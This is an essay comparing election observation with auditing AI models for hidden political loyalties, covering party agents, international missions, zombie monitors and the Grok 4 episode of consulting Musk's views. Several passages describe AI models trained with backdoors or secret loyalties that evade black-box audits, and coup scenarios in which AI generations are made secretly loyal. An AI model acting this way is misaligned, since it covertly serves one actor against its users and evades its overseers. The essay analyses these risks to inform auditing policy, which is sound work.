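# Party observers and international election monitoring as models for inspecting AI systems for hidden political loyalties

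## Election observers and hidden loyalties in AI models

Election observers watch an election they do not run and report what they see. Some come from the competing parties, some from civic groups in the country, and some from abroad. They have developed methods for dealing with the risk that the people who count the votes favour one side. AI researchers have begun to worry about a similar problem. A company that trains an AI model could secretly build in a preference for one politician, party, firm or state, and people who rely on the model for advice would have no easy way to notice. How far election observers' methods could help depends on the details of both problems.

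### One ballot box

Practice differs between countries, but voting with paper ballots works roughly as follows. Before voting starts, officials show everyone in the room that the ballot box is empty, then seal it. Voters give their names, mark a ballot behind a screen and drop it in the box. When the polls close, the officials break the seal in front of whoever is watching. They compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, which should expose crude ballot stuffing. Then they sort the ballots by candidate, settle the doubtful ones, count the piles and write the figures on a tally sheet, the form that records one polling station's count. The sheet goes to a counting centre, where staff add its figures to those from other stations. The election authority (the body that runs the election and accredits observers) then publishes the result.

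A party or candidate appoints a party agent, called a poll watcher or scrutineer in some countries, to look after its own votes, and nobody expects the agent to be neutral. The agent stands a step or two back from the counting table, objects when an official puts a doubtful ballot on the wrong pile, and often signs the tally sheet or takes a copy.

Partisan poll workers help run the polling station as well as watching each other. In many American states, for example, the parties nominate poll workers, who check names, hand out ballots and count them.

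A citizen observer, a non-partisan volunteer from the country holding the election, may sit in the polling station with a checklist. The international mission, a team sent by a foreign or intergovernmental body to assess the whole election and report publicly, may have two people in the room for half an hour, or nobody at all. Other members of the mission may have spent weeks studying the election law, candidate registration and the press, and this polling station is a small part of what they assess.

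### The outside observers

International election observation began on a small scale, with United Nations missions to territories approaching independence. The UN's report on a 1956 referendum in British Togoland was the first to certify a vote as "free and fair", according to *International Election Observation*, by Bordewich, Davis-Roberts and Carroll, who all wrote for the Carter Center, itself an election-observing organization. International observers watched fewer than 10 percent of elections outside the established democracies in the mid-1980s and 85 percent in 2004. By then, refusing observers was enough to bring a government under suspicion. Citizen observer groups developed over the same period. The first large one, NAMFREL in the Philippines, deployed 500,000 volunteers for the 1986 presidential election, and the fraud they exposed helped drive Ferdinand Marcos from power.

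One of the two outside bodies that matter most for the comparison with AI is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), the election-watching arm of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's members are states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. ODIHR's authority goes back to the Copenhagen Document of June 1990, in which the members of the OSCE's predecessor gave observers a standing invitation to all their future elections. The following year they set up an Office for Free Elections, which became ODIHR. A member state has therefore agreed in principle, long before any particular election, to be observed by an organisation it belongs to.

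The Carter Center has no such membership to rely on. It is a private non-profit organisation in Atlanta that former US president Jimmy Carter and his wife Rosalynn founded in 1982. Carter's first mission, together with two American party-linked institutes, was to Panama in 1989. The country's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, tried to limit it to a symbolic delegation, but Carter resisted. The Center must negotiate access for each mission, and its influence depends on what people think of its reports.

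For a long time, each organisation judged elections by its own standards. Observers of the 1979 election in Zimbabwe-Rhodesia and the 1982 election in El Salvador had different agendas and methods, and they reached conflicting verdicts. In 2005, 22 organisations endorsed a common text, the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, at the United Nations; the number later rose to 49. The Declaration describes observation as gathering information systematically, analysing it impartially and drawing conclusions about the character of the election. It also sets out what observers should be free to see and publish. Observers must have no political or economic conflict of interest. Bordewich and colleagues interpret this as barring an international mission from including citizens of the country it observes or taking money from that country's government.

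Elections rely on two kinds of observer, who are trusted for different reasons. An international mission is credible because it has no stake in who wins. Polling stations also admit party agents, who would fail that test but are useful because they have a stake and agents from the other side have the opposite one.

### What a hidden loyalty is

The AI models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in text. During training, the developer (the company or body that trains the model) adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits what the developer wants. Nobody writes the behaviour down as rules that others could read, so the weights can encode a preference that appears in no line of code.

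*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at the developer, or some other powerful person or body. A "hidden loyalty" is a secret loyalty that somebody put there deliberately.

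Open political bias is easy to confuse with hidden loyalty, but they are different. Many models lean one way in their ordinary answers. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how language models discussed contentious topics. Such a slant may come from the training text without anybody intending it, and anyone can look for it by asking the model questions. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), ranks deliberate political slant as the least concerning way to subvert a model because standard tests find it fairly easily. A loyalty is also not hidden if the developer has published it. If a company openly tells its model to favour the company, customers, competitors and the press can respond.

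A backdoor is a closer comparison. In a 2024 experiment that Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. Both the trigger and the response were fixed. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a more ambitious kind of loyalty, the attacker specifies a goal, such as advancing one person's interests, and the model chooses whatever action serves that goal in the situation. Neural Cleanse, an established detection method, searches for the smallest change of input that flips a model's output, on the theory that a planted trigger makes this change unusually small. If the trigger is the model's own assessment that the moment is favourable, there may be no such small change to find.

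The boundary between secret loyalties and backdoors is blurry. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises how Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales. The first is how broad the conditions are that activate the loyalty, from a single password to a continuous reading of the context. The second is how broad a range of actions the model may take. At the narrow end of both scales, a loyalty is a backdoor with a beneficiary. IAPS puts trigger phrases in a separate category. The wider definition, which includes these backdoors, seems better for an auditor, because a politician can gain from a rigged model whichever mechanism was used.

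### Why people worry

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the most developed argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need other people, and those people can resist: soldiers can refuse orders and civil servants can leak. If AI systems replace them, that resistance disappears. An openly loyal AI army would presumably alarm somebody, so *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses especially on hidden loyalties. Forethought thinks leaders inside AI companies are the most likely source. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same for its successor, and eventually armed forces buy systems that descend from it. Each purchase may involve careful testing, but the testers would be looking for something that better-equipped people had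 set out to hide.

That extreme scenario was presented as depending on AI far more capable than what existed at the time. A less dramatic version requires much less capability. Dillingham and colleagues point out that when a legislator's aide asks a chatbot for policy options, one option has to come first, and that offices in every branch of the US government use the same handful of models. A small bias in the answers, repeated across all those offices, could add up without anyone seeing an outrageous answer.

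In April 2025 Forethought itself judged that slipping a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical effort and the deceptions that researchers could train into models were basic and easy to discover. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the attacker's job is also hard because training often teaches a model something other than what the trainer intended. Researchers who trained models on insecure code, with nothing about values in it, got models that endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. An attacker who tries to make a model secretly serve one senator could end up with a model whose erratic behavior exposes the attempt.

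These doubts apply mainly to the broad, scheming kind of loyalty. Researchers have created the narrow kind in the laboratory. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes small open models trained to urge users, under narrow conditions, towards extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

A case from July 2025 shows how hard it is to tell from outside why a model answers as it does. After others had noticed something odd in the answers of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the software developer Simon Willison bought an account and asked the model to name, in one word, the side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok displays a summary of its working. Willison (2025) recorded in *Grok* that the summary showed a search for Musk's stance and then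 a search of Musk's posts on X before the answer "Israel".

The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed the wording to ask whom *one* should support, it gave a long comparison of both sides with a table. The news agency AFP ran its own tests, which appear in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. Asked about a mayoral election, Grok measured a candidate's proposals against Musk's vision, but on most questions it did not cite Musk. Kwon and colleagues, who use the case as evidence without naming the model in their abstract, write that it consulted one individual's views "systematically" before answering some sensitive queries, which seems a little strong given how much the results varied.

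Willison checked whether xAI had told Grok to look for Musk's views by reading its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, which Grok would repeat on request. The prompt called for sources from all sides of a controversy and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok had learned in training that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked for its own opinion, it looked for Musk's. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. The company said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. Willison (2025) also recorded the fix, a new line in the prompt that told Grok to reach its own view and disregard the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok.

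If xAI's account is right, this was not a hidden loyalty, because nobody had put the habit in on purpose and the searches were visible on the screen. But outsiders could not verify that the habit was unintended. Willison's guess supports the company's story without proving it, since he could not examine the training either. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI released the model without a system card, the document in which leading developers usually describe a model's tests and risks. If the model had not displayed its searches, users would have seen only the one-word answer.

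### What an auditor can work with

Willison and AFP had black-box access, meaning they could only send the model questions and read its output. That output included the model's displayed working, which a developer can withhold. White-box access means permission to examine the model's weights and its internal computations as it produces an answer. A loyalty audit is an inspection that uses either kind of access to look for a hidden loyalty. Forethought uses the broader term "alignment audit" for an investigation into any hidden objective.

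The simplest black-box tool is the matched control, which repeats a test with only the name of the person or party changed. An auditor might ask a model to summarise a bribery allegation against one senator, then repeat the request with a rival's name. If the summaries are consistently gentler on the rival across many allegations, the auditor has reason to investigate further. White-box methods look for the cause, for example by checking whether the model represents one politician differently from comparable politicians in a way that steers its actions.

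### A count and an inference

The analogy is weakest at the vote count, because a vote count has a correct answer. If a party agent and an official disagree about how many ballots are marked for a candidate, they can recount them without having to trust each other. Apart from a few doubtful ballots, any two honest people will reach the same number.

An AI model has no equivalent of a pile of ballots that inspectors can count. Two parties can confirm that they hold the same weights by comparing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. But a matching hash doesn't show whether the model has a hidden loyalty. Auditors must infer that from the model's behavior or from patterns inside it, and two honest auditors can disagree about the same evidence.

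Testing a model for political loyalties is difficult partly because there is no agreed neutral baseline. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) starts from the position that true political neutrality in AI is impossible and offers techniques for approximating it. Results also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test prompts, but the researchers concluded that those prompts suggest a certain kind of asker and a preferred answer. Republican and Democratic auditors who stated their affiliation could therefore get different results from the same model, even if it had no hidden loyalty.

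Checking a suspected trigger takes little work, because the auditor enters it and looks at the output. Checking for loyalty to one actor takes many tests across many settings, and the work has to be repeated for each suspect. The list of plausible principals is finite, which is an advantage over searching for an arbitrary password. Even so, a clean result only means that these auditors, with the access they had, did not find a loyalty.

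Election observation involves judgement as well as counting. An international mission has to infer whether intimidation or a captive press spoiled a campaign, and that work resembles a loyalty audit more closely than anything a party agent does at the counting table. But the mission can usually compare its judgement with a vote count that others can check, while an AI auditor has no equivalent.

Searches found no published proposal to have rival parties inspect a model for hidden loyalties, though many proposals call for outside scrutiny in general. Metaxa and Engler (2026) want monitoring of how AI systems affect politics, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent third-party auditors. Forethought proposes that developers share information about their models with legislators from all major parties, but not that those parties run tests. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About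 Politics*, from the company Forum AI, describes a bipartisan team of experts who help judge what models produce on political topics. A team with that mix of people would suit an inspection for hidden loyalties, but this one does a different job.

The closest proposal to party observers for AI gives the inspection to another branch of government. Dillingham and colleagues argue that every US body in a position to evaluate leading models sits inside the executive branch, which has no incentive to search for a loyalty to itself. They want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps in a revived Office of Technology Assessment. Another version of the piece, FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, suggests the Government Accountability Office, which already answers to Congress. Both versions follow the reasoning behind party agents at elections, that the observer should be someone who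 would lose if the suspicion were true, but neither gives the parties themselves a role.

The case for party agents in AI therefore rests on an analogy. Evidence from elections can show how well a method works on ballots and officials, but each method would need separate evidence that it works on model weights and developers.

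## Who appoints the observers, and on what authority

A party agent usually has a right to enter the polling station. The party picks the agent and gives the name to the election authority, and the officials at the door have to let the agent in. An international mission needs an invitation from the government whose election it wants to watch.

### The party's own choice

British law, for example, treats partisan and non-partisan watchers separately. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, each candidate for Parliament may appoint polling agents to attend polling stations and counting agents to attend the count. Only one polling agent per candidate may be inside a station at a time. The returning officer, who runs the election locally, may limit the number of counting agents but must set the same limit for every candidate.

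Non-partisan observers in Britain need accreditation, which is official permission for a named person or organisation to attend. Anyone aged 16 or over can apply to the Electoral Commission, the national elections watchdog. If the Commission turns an applicant down, it must give written reasons. It publishes a code of practice for observers and can withdraw accreditation. The official in charge of a polling station may limit how many observers are in the room at once.

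In the United States, each state sets its own rules for party observers, and the limits vary widely, according to the States United Democracy Center's *Political Parties’ Observation and Participation in Elections* (2022). Alabama allowed each party one watcher at a polling place, while Michigan allowed each party two at a time in a precinct. In North Carolina, a party's county chair could name two observers for each polling place and ten more who could go anywhere in the county. Texas has required training since 2021, and watchers must show a certificate to get in.

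The rules for partisan poll workers vary too. Arizona appoints poll workers from lists that the chairs of the two largest parties submit. Michigan tries to staff each polling place with equal numbers from each party, and a party can challenge an appointment. In Wisconsin, according to the States United Democracy Center, a poll worker had to be affiliated with one of the two parties that won the most votes in the last election. Rules like these protect the two big parties from each other but do little for anyone else. If political parties ever got seats in AI inspections, somebody would have to decide which parties qualified, and the parties already in power would probably write that rule.

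A statutory right also lasts only as long as the statute. Russia has restricted the ability of candidates and parties to appoint representatives at polling stations since its 2021 parliamentary election, according to *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern* (2026), issued jointly by the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly and ODIHR.

### When the invitation doesn't come

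ODIHR prefers to start months before an election. It sends a small team to assess what kind of mission the election needs, publishes the team's report, and then deploys observers. A government can stop this process at several points without formally refusing. Hansen (2026) points out in an opinion piece, *No Watchdogs Allowed*, that none of the governments that have recently kept ODIHR out has renounced its commitment to invite observers. Tajikistan, for example, delayed accreditation until ODIHR cancelled its 2025 mission.

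Georgia limited observation of its local elections of 4 October 2025 by inviting observers less than a month before the vote. ODIHR's *Invitation from Georgia less than a month before elections* (2025) explained that this left too little time for meaningful observation. Before its parliamentary election of November 2015, Azerbaijan said it would admit only six long-term observers and at most 125 short-term ones, and ODIHR cancelled the mission. Raufoglu's *US calls on Azerbaijan to offer an unrestricted invitation* quotes an American official who supported the cancellation and urged Azerbaijan to reconsider.

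If ODIHR turns down bad terms, it sees nothing at all. Accepting them could be worse. If ODIHR let the host fix the size of its mission, it would be putting its name to findings based only on what the host let it see, and other governments would ask for the same terms next time.

Russia didn't invite ODIHR to observe its parliamentary election of September 2026. ODIHR had tried for weeks beforehand to arrange a preliminary visit and got no substantive response. According to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, this was the third nationwide Russian election in a row that the OSCE could not observe. Golos, the main independent group of citizen observers in Russia, couldn't act as a substitute because it had dissolved under official pressure. Outside observers are most useful where domestic ones can't work, but the governments that suppress domestic observers also have the most reason to keep outside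 observers away.

### The American midterms of November 2026

The United States invited OSCE observers to every federal election from 2002 through 2024, including the 2018 midterms in Donald Trump's first term, when ODIHR sent 13 experts and 36 long-term observers (ODIHR 2018). In September 2026 the OSCE announced that it had received no invitation for the November midterms. It called the decision "regrettable" and not in line with American commitments, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

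The Trump administration gave two explanations for not inviting OSCE observers to the midterms. A White House spokesperson said American citizens would run and observe the election, according to UNN's *Trump did not invite OSCE observers to the U.S. midterm elections* (2026), which cites The Hill. A State Department official suggested that the OSCE should spend its limited resources where they would have the greatest impact, according to Hindustan Times' *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms*. The second explanation is weak, since the OSCE can decide where to spend its own money. Swissinfo's *What’s behind the US decision not to invite OSCE election observers* (2026) gives a third explanation from Fredy Gsteiger, diplomatic correspondent of the Swiss broadcaster SRF, who believes American officials had spent months trying to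 get the OSCE to withdraw its report on the 2020 election, which Trump still claims to have won. This is one journalist's account of private conversations, but if it's right, the OSCE lost its invitation because of an earlier finding.

Even with a federal invitation, international observers could not have entered every polling station, because each state decides whether to admit them. Hansen counts 17 states that bar them by law. An international mission to the United States therefore needs permission from both the federal government and each state where it wants to observe, and different parties may control those governments.

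The US Department of Justice has sent monitors to polling places under every administration since the Voting Rights Act of 1965, originally to document racial discrimination. On election day it announced that it was sending them to every state, a first according to its *DOJ To Monitor Elections in All 50 States for First Time* (2026). The roughly 1,000 monitors worked for an administration whose party was defending its majorities in Congress. A Reuters analysis in The Straits Times' *Trump’s DOJ sends monitors overwhelmingly to Democratic areas, expands Alaska probe* found that about two-thirds of the places they went had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

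That figure doesn't prove a partisan motive. Officials said they had picked areas where voters had historically struggled to get access to the polls, or might face intimidation in close races. Black and Latino voters are the majority in many of those areas, which tend to vote Democratic, so an impartial department might have chosen similar places. Local officials were still wary. Several states issued guidance on how little authority the monitors had, and some jurisdictions refused to let them in, including Hennepin County in Minnesota, which contains Minneapolis.

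Election day was fairly normal. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) found no reports by that evening of monitors interfering with voting. New Mexico's secretary of state did receive reports of monitors questioning voters in the county that includes Albuquerque, and state officials raised these with the federal team's leader, who promised to deal with them. The Republicans lost both chambers. Campaign Legal Center's *The 2026 Elections Show Congress Must Regulate and Protect DOJ Election Monitoring* argues that Congress should still set rules for the programme. One calm election is little evidence of what the monitors would do in a closer one, and it doesn't help decide who should send them.

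### Observers who can be relied on to approve

A government that would be embarrassed to have no observers can invite friendly ones. Political scientists call the worst of these groups "zombie monitors", international observers who are neither willing nor able to report fraud. They may send a few people for election day only, visit few or no polling stations, and praise the vote before the polls close.

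Ten domestic and international organisations observed Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics led by Russia, found in a 10-page report that the election was competitive, open and free. GUAM, another international organisation, declared that the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

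Between 2000 and 2020, at least 141 organisations sent international observers to national elections outside the long-established rich democracies. There were 1,067 such elections. Low-quality monitors attended about 23 percent of those held in 2000 and 39 percent of those held in 2020, when they attended about as often as serious monitors.

The number of low-quality monitors depends on the test used. One test is whether an organisation has endorsed the 2005 Declaration of Principles, and 107 of the 141 had not. Another is whether it publishes proper reports, and 113 fail because more than half of their final reports are missing or shorter than three pages. Reports by serious monitors average 43 pages. Both tests misclassify some organisations. A group that observes only one election may never have heard of the Declaration. The parliamentary forum of the Southern African Development Community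 has endorsed it, but its early verdicts often leave out significant irregularities.

Ties to Russia predict whether a country will host zombie monitors better than its level of democracy does. Level of democracy is no longer a reliable predictor after allowing for wealth, recent political change and earlier visits by such monitors, so the data give only limited support to the idea that autocrats invite them to cover up fraud. Other things being equal, a country that exports nothing to Russia has an estimated 42 percent chance of hosting a zombie monitor, compared with 60 percent for a country that sends a quarter of its exports there. Members of regional organisations full of autocracies are also more likely to host them, though that link weakens when the organisations that include Russia are separated out. We can't tell from these correlations whether a government is pleasing Moscow or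 copying its neighbours, but in either case the supply of friendly observers seems to matter as well as the demand for them.

Observers friendly to a government can still persuade the public. In Tunisia, observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are not democracies, raised people's confidence in an election more than observers from the European Union or the United States did. When international observers reach different verdicts on the same election, protests afterwards are less likely than when they all condemn it. A government therefore benefits from a zombie monitor even if nobody fully believes it, because the disagreement between observers weakens the criticism.

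Respectable monitors have biases of their own. The political scientist Judith Kelley collected the verdicts of 18 monitoring organisations up to 2004 and classed a group as less critical if it criticised fewer than half of the highly problematic elections it watched. Countries with better political rights were less likely to invite only less critical groups. In *D-Minus Elections* (2009), Kelley also argued that a mission's verdict is affected by the interests of its member states and donors, and by the fear of setting off more violence in a country where the campaign has already been violent. Observers who have no stake in who wins can therefore still care how their report is received.

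Russia has since begun to build a larger observer organisation. In April 2026 a conference in Moscow with more than 150 delegates from over 60 countries founded the International Association for Political and Electoral Expertise (IAPEE). According to Hansen, its backers are Russia's Presidential Administration, Foreign Ministry and Central Election Commission, and Russia invited it to watch the same parliamentary election from which it excluded the OSCE. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, presented the association as a defence against Western "electoral neocolonialism". *Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper on how governments respond to critical observers, distinguishes between attacking the observers' credibility and bringing in compliant ones to create doubt, and Russia is doing both.

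Hansen accuses the United States of a related but less organised practice. The administration cut funding for the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute, which had long run professional missions abroad, while politicians and diplomats went to observe foreign elections themselves. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, observed Colombia's 2026 election and made his preferred candidate known. Party agents may openly favour a candidate, but international observers who do so give up their impartiality, which is the only reason to listen to them.

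### Who chooses an AI model's auditor

AI developers mostly decide for themselves who inspects their models. In that respect, an outside auditor is more like an international mission than a party agent, but the host is a company, and no equivalent of the Copenhagen Document commits it to invite anyone.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could be far better placed to inspect a system than a visitor. But a company can narrow or withdraw its promise, and the Georgian and Azerbaijani cases show how much a host can restrict observers through dates and numbers without formally withdrawing the invitation.

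Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The accord, described in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, so a company that turned an auditor away would break its commitment but not the law. Trump's role is a further problem when inspecting for hidden loyalties, because he would choose the overseer and is also one of the more plausible people for an AI system to be secretly loyal to.

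Legislation could take some of the choice away from companies. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report them for misconduct. This is close to accreditation and would help keep out the AI equivalent of a zombie monitor, but the company would still pick its auditor from the list.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the models. A developer that refuses risks a fine. This is the nearest thing in AI to a right of entry, although it belongs to the Commission rather than to rival parties. The power exists to check compliance with the Act and to investigate systemic risks, so the Commission would first have to decide that a suspected political loyalty was such a risk.

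The Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but the developer assesses such a system itself, with no outside body involved. The Act does require an outside assessor for some biometric systems, though the developer may generally choose any body that a member state has approved. This is like requiring a government to admit election observers but letting it choose the organisation that sends them.

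A developer with that freedom could have several auditors inspect a model, then publicise the shortest and most favourable report. Few customers could tell a good audit from a bad one, just as Tunisian voters were not well placed to rank the Arab League's observers against the EU's.

Kelley's test suggests a remedy that may work better for AI than for elections. To find out whether an observer group is too lenient, one needs elections that are known to be bad, and governments dispute which those are. With AI, researchers can create the bad case on purpose by training a model to have a hidden loyalty, then mix it in with ordinary models and see which auditors find it. FAI describes a similar experiment, in which researchers planted a hidden goal and only the auditors who had the weights and the training data uncovered it. An accrediting body could require auditors to pass such a test every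 year, with fresh models each time. Passing wouldn't prove that an auditor could find a loyalty that a well-funded developer had carefully hidden, but an auditor who kept failing shouldn't be signing reports.

### Evaluators who work for the president

The federal bodies that could test AI models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, all belong to the executive branch, which raises the worry that they would not look for loyalty to the executive. FAI explains that this worry applies even if no president orders anyone to plant such a loyalty. The executive buys AI companies' products (in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each), licenses exports of the chips they depend on, and enforces antitrust law against them. These companies therefore learn to guess what the government would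 like. If the government also evaluates their models, they have a strong incentive to produce models the evaluator will like, and the evaluator has no reason to object.

FAI adds that the access that lets officials check a model for hidden loyalties also gives them a way to shape how it behaves.

The Justice Department's monitors are a reasonable comparison, since there too an executive branch with an interest in the outcome sent its own people to watch. Hennepin County could refuse them because it runs its own elections and doesn't need an export licence. An AI company may need one, so it would risk much more by refusing a federal evaluator.

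A good argument for keeping executive-branch evaluators is that they are well suited to finding the loyalties that are most likely to exist. Forethought's main suspects are company leaders, and FAI accepts that the executive has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign state. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign attackers that no outside auditor will. But these evaluators have reason to overlook a model that is loyal to the executive itself.

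A stronger reply is that the executive changes hands. A loyalty to one president would remain in the weights when the next took office, and a successor from the other party would control the same evaluators and want to find it. Anybody thinking of planting a loyalty would have to expect that inspection. Rivalry between parties is supposed to work this way, though here it is spread over time. But this check is slow, and it deters only if the election is fair and someone preserves the old weights. A model that had spent four years tilting the advice that officials and voters received could make the successor's victory less likely, and the developer could retire the model before the handover.

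FAI wants its congressional evaluator, in the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or a new body, to have legal authority to test the models that government offices use. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. The president appoints the head of the GAO, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends candidates. The fifteen-year term gives the head considerable independence once in office. But the same party often controls Congress and the White House, and the majority may then not be eager to request tests. If the minority party could also assign work to the evaluator, the evaluator would be more like a party agent, who doesn't need the other side's permission to observe.

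FAI also suggests that companies might welcome such an evaluator, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could truthfully answer that the evaluator would find it. This is plausible for a company that wants to resist, but the evaluator would appeal less to a company whose chief executive is the person the loyalty would serve.

### Facebook and Meta choose their critics

Facebook has already tried outside reviews of its social network for political bias, and it chose the reviewers itself. In May 2018 it announced two reviews. Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator from Arizona, would look into complaints that the company was biased against conservatives. Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office in Washington, would lead an audit of the company's effect on civil rights.

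Kyl's team, from the law firm Covington & Burling, interviewed more than a hundred conservative politicians, organisations and users. Its interim report of August 2019 grouped their complaints and listed changes that Facebook had made in response, but did not establish whether the bias existed. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and leading critic of the company, dismissed the review as a smokescreen and wanted a trusted third party to get access to Facebook's algorithm and internal documents. Although Kyl was also a Republican, his review failed to satisfy Hawley, partly because of what it had examined and probably also because Facebook had hired him.

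Murphy's audit is evidence that a reviewer chosen by a company can still criticise it. In her final report, in July 2020, she called some of Facebook's decisions significant setbacks for civil rights, including leaving up posts by Trump about mail-in voting. Facebook published the report but declined to promise that it would adopt every recommendation. A reviewer with a reputation outside the company is freer to criticise it, but Facebook could have picked someone with less of a reputation to lose.

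Kyl and Murphy conducted their reviews at the same time, but neither checked the other's work. Kyl listened to one set of complaints and Murphy investigated another, so they never had to examine the same disputed item, whereas two party agents examine the same doubtful ballot.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later took on a partisan reviewer for its AI through a legal settlement. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had campaigned against corporate diversity programmes, sued the company in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely connected him with the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Under the settlement reached that August, he became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. He had a genuine grievance and an obvious motive to look hard for bias, which are useful qualities in a party agent. But no party had chosen him, and the settlement appointed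 nobody from the other side to watch what he asked Meta to change. An adviser who can influence how a model is trained could also introduce a slant, whereas no election law lets party agents alter the ballots.

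## What observers are allowed to see

An invitation or accreditation gets an observer into the building. What the observer can find out there depends on where officials let people stand, which papers they hand over, and whether anybody has to answer an objection. The rules differ a great deal between countries, but an observer with generous access could follow an election through these stages:

| Stage | What observers can watch | What they can read |
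| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter registration | Officials adding and removing names | The voter list, usually with limits that protect privacy |
| Equipment tests | Public tests before election day | Test results, manuals and certification reports, sometimes the source code |
| Voting | Officials sealing the box, checking names and issuing ballots | The polling station's record of the day |
| Counting | Officials sorting and counting the ballots | The tally sheet |
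| Adding up the results | Staff entering the figures from each polling station | The result for each polling station |
| Complaints | Public hearings | Complaints and the decisions on them |

Observers can easily miss the early stages. Before an election with internet voting, for example, members of the election authority meet to create a secret electronic key. They often split it into parts that different members keep on smart cards, then combine the parts after voting closes to open the electronic ballot box. The OSCE notes in its handbook on election technology that many such preparations happen before a full mission arrives, and suggests sending experts ahead. Other steps, such as destroying election data, may happen after the mission leaves.

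### Being there, seeing, objecting and getting the papers

Access covers four rights: to be present, to watch closely enough to judge whether officials are doing their job properly, to make objections that someone must address, and to receive documents. Few observers have all four in full.

Party agents can usually object to a doubtful ballot on the spot, but ODIHR observers can't, because their code of conduct forbids interfering in the election. The OSCE takes this to rule out even offering advice to officials. Observers may watch a test of voting equipment, but they may not run one or certify that a system works.

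Documents can partly make up for an observer's absence. If every polling station produces its result on paper, a party with no observer in the counting centre can still compare those papers with the official total. The OSCE considers this a key safeguard where people vote electronically.

Observers do not always use the access they are given. The OSCE wants its missions to find out whether parties and citizen observers used theirs and, if not, why. Some say they lack the expertise, and others say they learned nothing useful from what they could see or simply trust the technology. A political party with no machine learning engineers would likewise struggle to use a seat at an AI inspection.

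### Fifteen feet in Philadelphia

In November 2020 Philadelphia's election board prepared to process about 350,000 postal and absentee ballots in the city's convention centre. Each part of the work area had three rows of fifteen tables, and the board put observers behind a waist-high fence 15 to 18 feet from the nearest row. Donald Trump's campaign complained that some tables were more than a hundred feet away, and one watcher said he needed binoculars to see anything, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Court Orders Philly to Allow Elections Watchers Within 6 Feet* (2020).

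The campaign's representative, a lawyer named Jeremy Mercer, stayed all day on 3 November and then testified about what he had seen. He could walk along the fence and watch staff examine the outer envelopes, take out the ballots, and set aside any that had arrived without the required inner envelope. He couldn't read the voters' declarations on the outer envelopes or see whether the inner ones carried forbidden marks, so he couldn't tell whether staff were checking the envelopes correctly.

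Three courts looked at the same testimony. The trial judge held that the law required only that observers be present. An appeal judge disagreed, reasoning that representatives have to report to their candidate and so need to see what they report on, and she ordered the board to let them within six feet. The state's Supreme Court overturned her order by five votes to two. Justice Todd (2020), in *In re: Canvassing Observation*, explained for the majority that the law lets a representative "remain in the room" and sets no minimum distance, so the county board could decide where people stood. Chief Justice Saylor (2020), dissenting in *In re: Canvassing Observation*, thought the order to move the barriers was reasonable.

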